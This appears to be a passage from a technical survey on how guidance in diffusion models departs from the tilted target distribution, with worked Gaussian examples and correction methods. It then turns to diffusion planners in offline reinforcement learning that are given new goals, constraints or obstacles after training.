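The exact guidance term for a reward r is ∇ log E[exp(r(x_0)) | x_t]. For the tilted distribution the reward is γ · log p(c | x_0), so the two terms to compare are:

- exact term: ∇ log E[p(c | x_0)^γ | x_t]
- guidance term: ∇ log (E[p(c | x_0) | x_t])^γ

The exact term raises the target's probability to the power γ for each possible clean image and then averages, whereas guidance averages first and then applies the power. The two agree at γ = 0 and γ = 1 but in general at no other weight. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, explain that the operations don't commute, since adding noise to a tilted distribution differs from tilting a noisy one. The mismatch occurs even with a perfect noise-level classifier or perfect conditional and unconditional predictions, so it is separate from the bias of classifiers trained on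 clean data.

### An example with three different answers

*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) gives a case where every distribution has a formula. The condition c is drawn from N(0, 1), and the sample x is c plus normal noise of variance 1. Given c = 0, x follows N(0, 1), and without a condition it follows N(0, 2).

At γ = 3 the logarithm of the tilted density is −3x²/2 + 2x²/4 = −x² plus a constant, so the density is normal with variance 0.5. For any γ the variance is 2/(γ + 1).

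Adding noise of variance v without scaling down the signal turns the tilted distribution into N(0, 0.5 + v), so the correct score is −x/(0.5 + v). Guidance instead combines the scores of N(0, 1 + v) and N(0, 2 + v). At γ = 3 this gives the score of a normal distribution with variance (1 + v)(2 + v)/(4 + v). At v = 1 that variance is 1.2 instead of 1.5, so guidance pulls samples inwards too strongly, with a score of −0.83 instead of −0.67 at x = 1.

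Each ODE step multiplies the sample by a number that depends only on the noise level. Multiplying these factors from very high noise down to zero gives a final variance of 2^(1−γ), which is 0.25 at γ = 3. The SDE also adds random noise, and its final variance is (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1), or about 0.39 at γ = 3. The table shows the variance at γ = 3 as the noise level falls.

| Noise variance v | Tilted distribution plus noise | Distribution whose score guidance uses | Samples from the SDE | Samples from the ODE |
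|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.43 | 9.31 | 9.24 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

At the end of sampling, guidance uses the correct score for the tilted distribution, but by then the samples are already spread more narrowly than that distribution. Guidance uses the score of a different distribution at each noise level, and no single noising process links these distributions, so a step that suits one level doesn't produce the right distribution for the next.

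Without guidance, the SDE and the ODE reach the same distribution. In this example, guidance makes their distributions differ even with exact scores and infinitely small steps, and the difference grows with γ. At γ = 10, the tilted distribution has variance 0.18, while the SDE gives 0.11 and the ODE gives 0.002. For very large γ, the SDE's variance is about half the tilted variance, while the ODE's variance halves each time γ rises by 1.

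### When the usual answer is right

Consider two classes with equal variance, N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1), and guide towards the right-hand class with the left-hand class as a negative prompt. With noise of variance v, the two scores differ by 2/(1 + v) at every x. The guided score is

(2γ − 1 − x)/(1 + v)

which is the score of N(2γ − 1, 1) with the same noise added. N(2γ − 1, 1) is also the tilted distribution for this pair, so both samplers reach it exactly. At γ = 3 it is centred on 5, four standard deviations from the centre of the class that the user asked for. Reaching the tilted distribution is therefore no guarantee of good samples.

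Models that generate text can show the same contrast. A masked diffusion model starts with every token hidden and reveals them one at a time. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) proved that guidance samples exactly from the tilted distribution when there is only one token to reveal, but generally doesn't when there are two. To choose the first token it reveals, the sampler needs that token's overall probability, summed over every possible value of the other token. Guidance tilts these sums, but sampling from the tilted distribution requires tilting the probabilities before summing them. Hiding a token is this model's version of adding noise, so here too, tilting and adding noise do not commute.

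### The random sampler as denoising and sharpening

Bradley and Nakkiran also used *Langevin dynamics* to explain what the guided SDE does instead. Langevin dynamics repeatedly moves a sample a small step in the direction of a score and adds fresh noise. After enough steps at a fixed noise level, the samples follow the density that has that score.

The SDE moves the sample by g² times the score, and the ODE by half as much. So an SDE step is an ODE step followed by a Langevin step. Give the ODE step the plain conditional score. The Langevin step then has to supply the rest of the guided score, and the algebra works out as

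γ · s_c + (1 − γ) · s_∅ = ½ · s_c + ½ · [(2γ − 1) · s_c + (2 − 2γ) · s_∅]

where s_c and s_∅ are the conditional and unconditional scores. The expression in square brackets is a guided score with weight 2γ − 1. The guided SDE therefore alternates between denoising towards the conditional distribution and sharpening towards a tilted distribution whose exponent is 2γ − 1.

In the normal example at γ = 3, the denoising step targets a variance of 1, and the sharpening step targets the tilt with exponent 5, whose variance is 0.33. The sampler takes only one sharpening step per noise level, which isn't enough to reach the tilt, so the final variance is between the two, at 0.39.

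In Bradley and Nakkiran's tests on the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL, images from ordinary guidance with 200 random steps looked about as strongly guided as images from 100 denoising steps with one Langevin step each. More Langevin steps per level usually improved the images, sometimes even at γ = 1. The equivalence covers only the random sampler. They leave open why the deterministic sampler, which gives a much sharper distribution in their example, looks similar to the random one on real images.

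### Samples move to the far edge of the class

The normal example has only one cluster, so it can show guided samples with the wrong width but not in the wrong place. Chidambaram and colleagues studied two classes that don't overlap. For clean data, p(c | x) is then 1 throughout the wanted class and 0 throughout the other. Raising 1 or 0 to a positive power doesn't change it, so the tilted distribution equals the plain conditional distribution for every γ > 0. But in their simulations, guided samples gathered at the edge of the wanted class furthest from the other class.

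This happens because noise blurs the two classes into each other, so p_t(c | x) is no longer 0 or 1 and its gradient pushes samples away from the other class. The push disappears when the noise does, but by then the samples have already moved.

Chidambaram and colleagues proved this for classes that occupy two mirrored intervals on a line. As the weight grows, almost all the ODE's samples end in a shrinking stretch just inside the outer end of the wanted interval. Their bound on the width of that stretch is inversely proportional to the square root of the logarithm of γ − 1, so raising γ − 1 from 10 to 10,000 only halves it.

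They also studied the normal classes N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1), for which samples move outwards roughly in proportion to the square root of γ − 1. At γ = 7.5, the tilted density for the right-hand class peaks at about 1.6, but solving the guided ODE numerically from a starting noise of zero gives a sample at about 3.1.

Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *Angle Domain Guidance* for several normally distributed classes, one of which lies on the outside of the group. From the same starting noise, the guided ODE always puts a sample of that class further out than the unguided conditional ODE does. They also measured Stable Diffusion 3.5's latent samples for 100 prompts, before decoding to pixels. The samples' distance from zero grew with the guidance weight, and the images became more saturated. This fits the theorem, although nothing shows that each prompt behaves like an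 outer class.

#### Errors and coarse steps make the overshoot worse

In the non-overlapping example, a strongly guided path moves beyond the data and then returns as the noise falls. A network has seen almost no training examples in that outer region. Chidambaram and colleagues constructed scores with arbitrarily small average error and showed that a large enough weight still leaves most samples outside the data. They suggest using the largest weight at which the path doesn't move out and back.

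Sampling with few steps adds a further overshoot. With γ = 3 in the running example, the exact guided ODE ends at +1, matching the tilted distribution. But a single DDIM step from noise variance 1 to zero noise moves a sample at x = 0 to its predicted clean value of 3.

*Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the error caused by taking too few sampling steps from the gap between the guided and tilted distributions. In a model with normal distributions, DDIM with too few steps overshoots to the far side of the class. Avoiding this at γ = 7.5 takes at least 74 steps over a typical noise range. Zhang's correction changes one coefficient in the DDIM step and needs no extra network passes. On CIFAR-10 it had a better FID than ordinary guidance in all nine settings tested, though another image-quality metric sometimes favoured ordinary guidance. So some of the oversaturation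 seen at large weights comes from the step size and would remain even if the guided ODE had the right target.

### An exact formula for the deterministic sampler

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the distribution that the guided ODE produces from exact scores. Up to a constant, its density at x is

p(x | c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ) · exp(−½ γ(γ − 1) ∫ g(s)² · ‖d_s(X_s)‖² ds)

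X_s is the path the sampler follows to reach x, and d_s is the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores at noise level s.

The first two factors are the tilted distribution. The exponential corrects it by lowering the density of any sample whose path ran through regions where the two scores disagreed strongly. The factor γ(γ − 1) is zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1, so the correction has no effect there. If the two scores differ by the same amount at every x, as with the two classes of equal variance, the exponential is the same for every sample and becomes part of the constant.

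In the normal example at γ = 3, the integral equals x²/3, so the exponential becomes exp(−x²). The tilted density is also proportional to exp(−x²). Their product, exp(−2x²), is proportional to a normal density with variance 0.25, which matches the direct calculation. The density at x = 1, relative to the density at 0, is 37% of what it would be under the tilted distribution.

Jiang and Ma tested the formula on ten points spaced evenly around a circle. The condition makes four neighbouring points twice as probable as the other six. With 200,000 samples per setting and weights from 3 to 9, the predicted and observed shares of the ten points differed by 1% to 2% in total.

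The tilted distribution gives the four favoured points equal shares at every guidance weight, but the guided sampler did not. At γ = 9, it drew the rarest of the four only 10% as often as the most common. The two points at the ends of the favoured group, next to the unfavoured points, almost disappeared from the samples.

The formula also covers a weight that changes with the noise level. Each level then contributes in proportion to γ − 1 at that level and to the rate at which the forward process adds noise. On a standard schedule, that rate is 200 times higher at the noisy end than at the clean end, so a constant weight has most of its effect in the early, noisy steps. At γ = 9, moving guidance away from those steps raised the rarest favoured point's share from 10% to 81% of the most common one's.

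For photographs, nobody can evaluate the formula directly, because it needs the true densities and a complete path for each sample. It also assumes that both scores are gradients, but the outputs of trained networks may not be.

### Magnified features and the image grown from zero noise

All of these results use the true unconditional distribution, but trained unconditional models are often much weaker than conditional ones. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) model this weakness in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. Their conditional distribution has several normal clusters, all equally far from a common centre, and their unconditional distribution is a single normal distribution at that centre with the same covariance Σ as each cluster.

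In this model, the density of the guided ODE's samples is the product of two factors:

- **An enlarged version of the conditional distribution.** Each cluster moves γ times as far from the centre and its covariance becomes γΣ. Whatever distinguishes a cluster from the average is therefore magnified.
- **A weight that depends on the starting noise.** If the ODE reaches x from the starting noise z, the weight is proportional to exp(−(γ − 1)‖z‖²/(2γ)), with lengths measured relative to Σ. It is largest for the sample that grows from z = 0.

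The ODE would produce the enlarged distribution if its starting noise had γ times the usual variance. The actual starting noise is narrower, so the ODE over-represents samples close to the one it produces from a starting noise of zero.

With only one cluster, the two factors multiply to give exactly the tilted distribution, because this is the equal-variance case again, but with more clusters they don't. For example, take clusters at −3 and +3 with variance 1, and an unconditional distribution N(0, 1). At γ = 3, the tilted distribution is almost exactly two bell curves of variance 1, centred at −9 and +9. The guided samples also form two groups, but these are shifted towards zero. The median of the positive samples is 8.1, compared with 9 for the tilted distribution.

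Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the weight never becomes narrower than a normal curve with covariance Σ, however large γ gets. Their theory therefore predicts that guidance favours one kind of image without eliminating the others.

#### The check on image models

They tested these predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX-Klein-9B, which generate images from text, and on generators they had trained on ImageNet classes. Starting from zero noise gave damaged images on some prompts because the networks had not been trained on such an input. They therefore set only the coarse patterns in the noise to zero and kept the fine ones. This preserves most of zero noise's effect on the layout.

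The most informative test used prompts whose images split almost evenly between two versions at γ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. For each prompt, the test used the same 512 starting noises at every weight, and a vision-language model labelled the images. On FLUX-Klein-9B, the version that appeared in the zero-noise image became more common as γ rose, but the other version still appeared even at high weights. The prediction could have failed here, because the zero-noise image determined which version should become more common.

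The evidence for magnification is weaker. The samples were grouped into clusters, and movement was measured along the line from the average unconditional sample to each cluster's centre at γ = 12. Samples moved along these lines as γ rose but didn't move along random directions. Some movement was inevitable, since each line ends where the strongly guided samples were. At large weights the clusters also leaned inwards, as the theory predicts, and the choice of line doesn't explain this.

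### Does the gap close in high dimensions?

These examples have one or two dimensions, while images have many thousands. Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* that the distortion disappears as the number of dimensions d grows. Their data form two normal clusters of variance 1, centred on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of √d from it. With d = 2, guided samples overshoot the centre of the wanted cluster and vary too little. With d = 200, a set of 10,000 guided samples was practically indistinguishable from unguided conditional ones, even at γ = 16.

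They explain this by dividing the sampling run into two phases. At high noise, the sample could still end up in either cluster, and guidance steers it to the right one. Once its cluster is settled, the other is so far away that the conditional and unconditional scores are equal. The guidance term is then zero, and the conditional score alone determines the rest of the run.

They recover the conditional distribution, which in their setting is also the tilted distribution, because p(c | x) is almost exactly 1 throughout a well-separated cluster. Their result therefore shows that a guided sampler can draw from the tilted distribution when tilting leaves the conditional distribution essentially unchanged.

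The separation between the classes is one limit on how far this carries over to images. Guidance acts only along the line through the two centres, and the distance between them grows from 2.8 standard deviations at d = 2 to 28 at d = 200. Text prompts don't separate images so cleanly, since a photograph of a dog on a beach fits many captions.

The noise in the reverse SDE also matters. After a sample commits to a class, the noise gradually erases its early overshoot, and a larger separation between the classes leaves more time for this. The ODE adds no noise. For a normal cluster, it preserves each sample's distance from the centre in standard deviations, so an early overshoot remains. In the example with classes at −1 and +1, the overshoot at γ = 7.5 was about 2.1 standard deviations, and it is still about 2.1 when the centres move out to −14 and +14, roughly their distance at d = 200. High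 dimension alone doesn't remove the overshoot from the deterministic sampler, which many image generators use. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues link the loss of variety seen in practice to the effects of finite dimension.

### Samplers that do reach the tilted distribution

Langevin dynamics offers one repair. A sampler that took very many Langevin steps at each noise level, using the guided score, would follow the noisy tilted densities all the way down and finish on the tilted distribution. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, point out that this is exact only with infinitely many steps. Their own method keeps the ordinary guided SDE and corrects its samples by reweighting:

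1. Start a batch of samples, called particles, from noise.
2. Move each particle with the usual guided SDE step.
3. Increase the logarithm of its weight by ½ g² γ(γ − 1) · ‖d‖² times the size of the step, where d is the difference between the two scores at the particle's position.
4. Resample the batch, so that particles with large weights are copied and those with small weights tend to disappear.

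The weight contains the same quantity as Jiang and Ma's correction, with the opposite sign. Guidance leaves too few samples where the two scores disagree, and the reweighting increases their share. In the normal example, the scores disagree more the further x is from zero, so the method copies the outer particles, which raises the variance from 0.39 to 0.5. With exact scores, small steps and an unlimited number of particles, the result is the tilted distribution.

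Computing the weights requires no additional network passes, because the sampler already computes both scores, but the method needs many particles. On Stable Diffusion XL, the weights varied so much that resampling kept only a few particles, and the whole batch ended as nearly the same image. Skreta and colleagues therefore ran a separate batch of 64 particles for each image. They also tried a "clipped" version, which divides the logarithms of the weights by a constant and resamples only during part of the run. It produced about 16 distinct images from 1,024 particles.

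The comparison of the methods used eight prompts that each asked for two objects in different colours, with 16 images per prompt. ImageReward predicts human preferences, and GenEval checks whether the requested objects and colours are present.

| Method | Weight γ | CLIP score | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 7.5 | 36.71 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Reweighting | 5.5 | 36.72 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
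| Reweighting, clipped | 5.5 | 37.85 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

Reweighting gave better scores, but it also used 64 times as many sampling runs and a different guidance weight, and the test covered only eight prompts. The clipped version did best, even though dividing the weights means it no longer aims at the exact tilted distribution. The comparison therefore doesn't show that getting closer to the tilted distribution improves images.

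Physical systems allow a cleaner test because the correct distribution is known. Skreta and colleagues trained a model of 13 interacting particles at a temperature of 2 and sampled from it at 0.8, which means raising the learned density to the power 2.5. Reweighting reduced the error in the distances between particles from 0.189 to 0.048.

*Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* (McDonald and Bartlett, 2026) avoids both the guidance term and the weights by changing only the model's input. The method covers data whose entries are all −1 or +1, and tilts of the form exp(b · x_0). In the one-dimensional example with noise variance v, the tilt changes the expected clean sample from tanh(x/v) to tanh(x/v + b), which is the original model's value at x + v · b. These shifted inputs can lie far from ordinary noisy data, so the generator needs a different training procedure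 that randomly rescales the data. After that, one network can sample for rewards, class labels and missing regions without further training.

### The weight and the target it names

In the normal example, the ODE at γ = 3 produces a variance of 0.25, which is the variance of the tilted distribution with exponent 7. To get the tilted distribution with exponent 3, a user would have to run the ODE at γ = 2, or the SDE at about γ = 2.35. The sampler still draws from a tilted distribution, but with a different exponent from the one the user specified, so a conversion table would fix the problem.

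With two classes that don't overlap, no such table exists, because every exponent gives the same tilted distribution and the guided samples at the edge of the class don't match it. The sampler favours distance from the other class, which isn't part of the stated objective. This may not matter to a user who wants attractive pictures, but someone who wants to know how often an outcome should occur, or wants samples in the right proportions, can't get either from γ.

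Missing the tilted distribution also moves samples further from the data than necessary. For any reward, the tilted distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the data distribution among all distributions with the same average reward, so a sampler that draws from a different distribution has a larger KL divergence for the same average match with the condition.

Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, use this fact to separate the target from the weight. A number λ specifies the target, the tilted distribution with exponent λ. The guidance weights, one for each sampling step, are free to take whatever values bring the sampler's actual output closest to it. Minimizing the KL divergence from the output distribution q to the target amounts to minimizing

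−λ · E_q[log p(c | x_0)] + KL(q ‖ p)

The first term rewards samples that match the condition, and the second penalizes departure from the original data distribution p. Neither density is available for images, but both terms can be estimated from the two scores along the sampling path. Chen and colleagues repeatedly generate samples, estimate the objective and adjust the weights.

On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels and on Stable Diffusion XL, the learned schedules balanced matching the condition against covering the data at least as well as constant weights did. They also concentrated guidance at particular noise levels. But all samples at a given step still share one weight, so the method can only produce the distributions that such schedules allow, which may not include the tilted distribution.

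## Can one diffusion planner be given new goals after training?

Diffusion models can also generate plans. Each sample is a sequence of states and actions instead of an image, and the target is a task, such as reaching a point in a maze. Planning is a good test of whether the target can be changed after training, because a simulator can measure whether a robot reached its new goal.

Most of the experiments are in *offline reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible. In the offline version, the policy learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try out actions itself. The *return* of a plan is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting slightly less.

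### Denoising a whole plan

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced a planner called Diffuser. It treats a plan as a two-dimensional array in which each column lists the state and action at one future time step. Diffuser learns to estimate the noise added to recorded plans, as an image diffusion model does with pictures. Its training doesn't use rewards.

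Diffuser denoises all the time steps together, because the right first move depends on where the plan has to end. Each denoising step only makes neighbouring time steps consistent with each other, but many such steps make the whole plan coherent. Trained only on straight paths, Diffuser could generate V-shaped ones by joining two straight paths where they cross.

To bring in the reward, each time step gets a yes-or-no label, "optimal", which has probability exp(r) when the reward at that step is r. This requires r to be zero or negative, which we can arrange by subtracting a constant from every reward without changing any gradient. The probability that all steps are optimal is the product of the separate probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of the rewards:

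log p(optimal | τ) = r(s_0, a_0) + r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_T, a_T)

Here τ is the plan, and s and a are its states and actions. The return therefore replaces the classifier's log-probability in Dhariwal and Nichol's formula. A second network, J, learns to predict the return from a noisy plan, and its gradient approximates the exact guidance term.

One round of planning works as follows:

1. Observe the current state of the robot.
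2. Fill the array with random noise.
3. Run the generator to get the mean μ of the next, slightly cleaner plan.
4. Compute the gradient of J at μ, which gives the change to each state and action that would raise the predicted return fastest.
5. Draw the next plan from N(μ + αΣ∇J(μ), Σ), where α is the guidance scale.
6. Overwrite the first state in the plan with the observed one.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until no noise is left.
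8. Carry out the first action, then start again from step 1.

Diffuser used 20 denoising steps on the locomotion tasks, in which a simulated robot has to run. On nine of these tasks, it averaged 77.5 points, where 100 is an expert's score. Two standard offline methods, CQL and IQL, scored 77.6 and 77.0, so Diffuser did about as well as existing methods when the objective stayed the same.

### Changing the goal in mazes and block stacking

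If the goal is a particular state, Diffuser doesn't need a gradient. After every denoising step, it overwrites the first state in the plan with the current state and the last with the goal, and the generator fills in the path between them. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used much the same method to fill the hole in the photograph of tree bark.

Janner and colleagues tested this in three mazes where the only reward is at the goal, which can be hundreds of steps away. The goal stayed in the same place in one version and moved at the start of every episode in the other. They used the same diffusion planner for both versions. IQL, the best of the other learned methods, had to be retrained with the goal as an input to handle the moving goal. They also compared against MPPI, a conventional planner that had access to the maze's true dynamics.

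| Goal | MPPI | IQL | Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16.2 | 47.0 | 119.5 |
| New in every episode | 21.5 | 16.9 | 129.4 |

Diffuser's score did not fall when the goal moved, while IQL's fell by almost two thirds. However, the recorded behaviour came from a controller that walked between random locations, so the new goals were similar to destinations in the training data. Diffuser also sets the goal by overwriting the final state, without a guidance term. The result therefore shows that the generator isn't tied to one goal, but it doesn't test replacing one guidance gradient with another.

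The block-stacking experiments test whether one diffusion planner can be given new goals after training. The generator learned from 10,000 demonstrations by a conventional planner, then had to perform three tasks with a simulated robot arm. A perfectly executed stack scores 100.

| Task | BCQ | CQL | Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a tower as high as possible | 0.0 | 24.4 | 58.7 |
| Stack the blocks in a given order | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
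| Match a new arrangement | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.9 |

The first task used no guidance. For the other two, Janner and colleagues added two guiding functions and left the generator unchanged. One function is a formula that rewards contact between the arm and the right block during the first 64 time steps. The other is a classifier that recognises whether one block is on top of another, and it had to be trained on the demonstrations. They could therefore target a new arrangement without retraining the generator, but a new kind of goal might need a new classifier. BCQ and CQL are weak baselines here, since neither plans ahead and both scored zero on the two guided tasks.

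### Making the goal an input

*Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) uses classifier-free guidance instead. Its planner, Decision Diffuser, takes the goal as a condition c, which can be a return between 0 and 1, a constraint that the plan satisfies or a skill that it demonstrates. Training drops the condition with probability 0.25, and sampling uses a guidance weight γ between 1.2 and 1.8. To get a good plan, the user sets the return to 1.

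Decision Diffuser generates only states. A separate network, the *inverse dynamics model*, predicts the action that leads from each state to the next. On the nine locomotion tasks, Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8, compared with 75.3 for Diffuser in the same table. On stacking tasks with one constraint, such as "block A above block B", it scored 60.4 and Diffuser scored 52.3.

Every training plan needs a label for its return, constraint or skill, and the user can only choose among conditions of that kind. But the user can combine them by adding their guidance terms:

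ε̂_guided = ε̂_∅ + γ · [(ε̂_1 − ε̂_∅) + (ε̂_2 − ε̂_∅)]

Here ε̂_1 and ε̂_2 are the predictions for two conditions. Subtracting a condition's term instead of adding it makes the planner avoid that condition. Each demonstration in the stacking test satisfied a single constraint, but when Ajay and colleagues asked for an order of three blocks, the planner scored 63.8, as well as it had with one constraint.

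A simpler test used a robot moving on a plane. Half of its training paths ended inside a circle of radius 1, and the other half ended outside a circle of radius 0.7. When given either constraint alone, the planner always satisfied it. When given both, 91.3% of its paths ended in the ring between the circles.

Adding the terms is exact only if the two conditions are independent given the *noisy* plan. In some places, Ajay and colleagues state the assumption for the clean plan, which is much easier to satisfy. Suppose a noisy plan has a 40% chance of ending inside the small circle, 20% in the ring and 40% outside the large circle. It then has a 60% chance of ending outside the small circle and a 60% chance of ending inside the large one. The product is 36%, but the chance of meeting both constraints is only 20%. The added terms follow the gradient of the product. This error would remain even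 if the model's predictions were perfect, and it may explain part of the drop from 100% to 91.3%.

A diffusion planner can also combine skills. A simulated four-legged robot learned from 2,500 demonstrations each of bounding, pacing and trotting. When asked to bound and pace at once, it switched between the two. A separate classifier assigned 60.1% of the time steps to one of those two gaits, 38.5% to the other and 1.4% to trotting.

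### A larger weight as a better policy

Imitating successful behaviour doesn't give the best behaviour. Suppose a recorded policy turns left and right equally often, and reaches the goal 20% of the time after a left turn and 10% after a right turn. Two thirds of the successful runs then start with a left turn, so a policy that imitates them turns left two thirds of the time, though it should always turn left. Guidance at γ = 3 raises the odds of a left turn from 2:1 to 8:1, so the policy turns left 89% of the time.

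Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) generalise this example in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*. The *advantage* of an action is how much more return it brings than the policy's average in that state. They prove that multiplying each action's probability by a non-negative, non-decreasing function of its advantage never makes the policy worse. Guidance aims to raise that function to the power γ, which preserves this guarantee. The proof assumes exact advantages and exact sampling from the tilted policy, which guided samplers generally don't achieve.

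For tasks with goals, the method needs no human labels and no estimate of the return. During training, the goal is a later state from the same recorded run, so any state can be the goal at run time. Frans and colleagues compared γ = 3 with γ = 1 on 24 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. With γ = 3, average success rose from 19% to 24% over the 17 tasks where the policy received the exact state, and from 10% to 17% over the seven tasks with camera images. Success in the largest point maze rose from 4% to 30%, but the hardest puzzle stayed at 0%.

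They also used a version for ordinary rewards. They first trained a value function, used it to label each recorded action good if its advantage was zero or more and bad otherwise, and then trained the policy with this label as its condition. In theory, γ should make no difference here, as with the non-overlapping classes of Chidambaram and colleagues, but in practice a larger γ still improved the results. If guided actions move to the far edge of the wanted class, as Chidambaram and colleagues' samples did, the policy avoids actions that are barely good, which could explain the gain.

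The designs differ in what a user can change without retraining the generator:

| Design | Changeable at run time | Labels needed in training |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, overwriting states | start and goal states | none |
| Diffuser, gradient guidance | the reward and its weight | none for the generator, rewards for the return network |
| Decision Diffuser | the requested return, constraint or skill, their combinations and the weight | a return, constraint or skill for every plan |
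| Goal-conditioned policy of Frans and colleagues | the goal state and the weight | none beyond the recorded states |
| Reward version of Frans and colleagues | the weight | a good or bad mark for every action |

In the last design, the reward determines the marks, so a new reward needs new marks and a new generator.

### Guiding one plan or choosing among many

A planner can also generate many plans without guidance and keep the one with the highest predicted return. For *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained more than 6,000 models to compare the options. In their method, a network called the *critic* scores the finished plans.

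The table shows average scores on three groups of tasks: a robot arm doing kitchen chores, a four-legged robot crossing a maze (AntMaze) and a point moving through a maze (Maze2D). Each planner generates states some number of time steps apart, called the *stride*. The table gives each method's best average among the strides tested.

| Tasks | One unguided plan | Classifier guidance | Classifier-free guidance | Best of many unguided plans |
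|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 64.5 | 62.3 | 88.6 | 83.8 |
| AntMaze | 68.3 | 71.3 | 57.1 | 83.2 |
| Maze2D | 58.8 | 127.3 | 93.5 | 163.6 |

Selection performed best on both kinds of maze, and classifier-free guidance performed best in the kitchen. Lu and colleagues suggest that this depends on the data. The maze recordings contain many near-optimal runs, so a batch of unguided plans is likely to include a good one, but most of the kitchen recordings are far from optimal. They think classifier-free guidance is weak in mazes because its target return stays fixed, while the return that is still achievable changes as the task progresses.

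Selection makes it easy to change the objective, because the scoring function only has to rate finished plans and needs no gradient. However, selection can only choose from the plans the generator already produces, so it fails when very few unguided plans meet the new goal.

### Adding obstacles at run time

Robots and cars often face requirements that weren't in their training data, such as a new obstacle. In *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards*, Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained one maze planner, a flow model, on collision-free paths and then added new rewards without changing the planner. The plain guidance applies these rewards to the expected clean plan. The table shows how often the plans reached the goal. The correction in the last column is a small extra network.

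| Added at run time | Plain guidance | Guidance with a learned correction |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed obstacles | 16% | 79% |
| Two further goals | 23% | 72% |
| Two moving obstacles | 42% | 61% |
| One fixed and one moving obstacle | 12% | 36% |

Plain guidance also made the generator violate constraints it had learned. Only 34% to 41% of the guided plans avoided the walls of the original maze, and some jumped across obstacles. A method that needs more computation, steering a set of particles instead of following a gradient, reached the goal every time, but 22% to 44% of its plans still hit a wall.

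The car planner by Mao and colleagues handles new scenes by adding guidance terms, as Decision Diffuser does. It was trained on scenes with either fixed or moving obstacles. For a new scene, the sampler adds a separate term for each obstacle condition to one shared unconditional prediction. This makes safe plans more likely, and a safety filter then enforces the limits by rejecting plans that collide or turn too sharply. The filter ranks the remaining plans higher if they are short, smooth and well clear of obstacles. If no plan passes after a fixed number of attempts, the car stops. Planning took 0.21 seconds on average. In tests with a small real car in scenes the planner hadn't trained on, the average distance to obstacles was 0.26 metres.

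*ReGuide* (2026) guides a robot's diffusion policy with a learned *dynamics model*, which predicts the results of an action. The dynamics model is trained on the policy's own successful and failed runs and shares the policy's image encoder, so it is tied to that policy. ReGuide then updates the policy on newly collected data. If the data come from guided runs, the policy learns part of the objective and keeps it even when guidance is switched off.

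### Failures that come from the generator

Running the planner without guidance is a simple way to check whether the generator itself causes failures. In the block-stacking task that used no guidance, Diffuser scored 58.7 out of 100, so the generator alone accounts for a large share of the failures there. *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (2024) attributes unreliable and infeasible plans to the generator's randomness. It proposes merging sampled plans into a tree and acting on the tree's most influential parts.

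Changes to the generator can matter more than the choice of guidance. When Lu and colleagues replaced a Transformer with a U-Net of comparable size and kept the same selection method, the best average score on the Kitchen tasks fell from 83.8 to 32.0. With the Transformer, the AntMaze average ranged from 29.6 to 83.2 when only the stride changed.

The generator also limits which new goals a planner can meet. Ajay and colleagues tried to combine two gaits by conditioning the network on the sum of their labels. The robot produced no recognisable gait, because no such input had appeared in training. Adding the two guidance terms did work, since each prediction then used a label from training. When no plan could meet both conditions, adding the terms did not help, and the planner behaved incoherently. Similarly, on the hardest puzzle tested by Frans and colleagues, success was 0% without a goal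 and with a goal at both γ = 1 and γ = 3, so guidance had no successful behaviour to strengthen.

Some failures come from neither part. For example, Decision Diffuser may generate a sensible sequence of states with a transition that isn't in the recordings, and its inverse dynamics model can then choose the wrong action.

### Failures that come from the guidance term

In the kitchen tasks, classifier guidance scored 62.3, slightly below the 64.5 of a single unguided plan. The generator could produce better plans, since selection scored 83.8. One possible explanation is that a network that ranks finished plans well can still have a poor gradient on noisy ones. Sahu and colleagues showed this for classifiers, but Lu and colleagues did not test whether it explains these scores. Ajay and colleagues point out that a value function trained on a fixed dataset can also overrate actions missing from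 that dataset, and its gradient then steers the plan towards them. Offline training can't correct this mistake, whereas online training would if the action brought a low reward.

Swapping in a new reward can mean retuning the scale of the gradient. Janner and colleagues used a scale of 0.1 on all their tasks except one, which needed 0.0001. Doubling every reward doubles the gradient, so a reward measured in different units needs a new scale.

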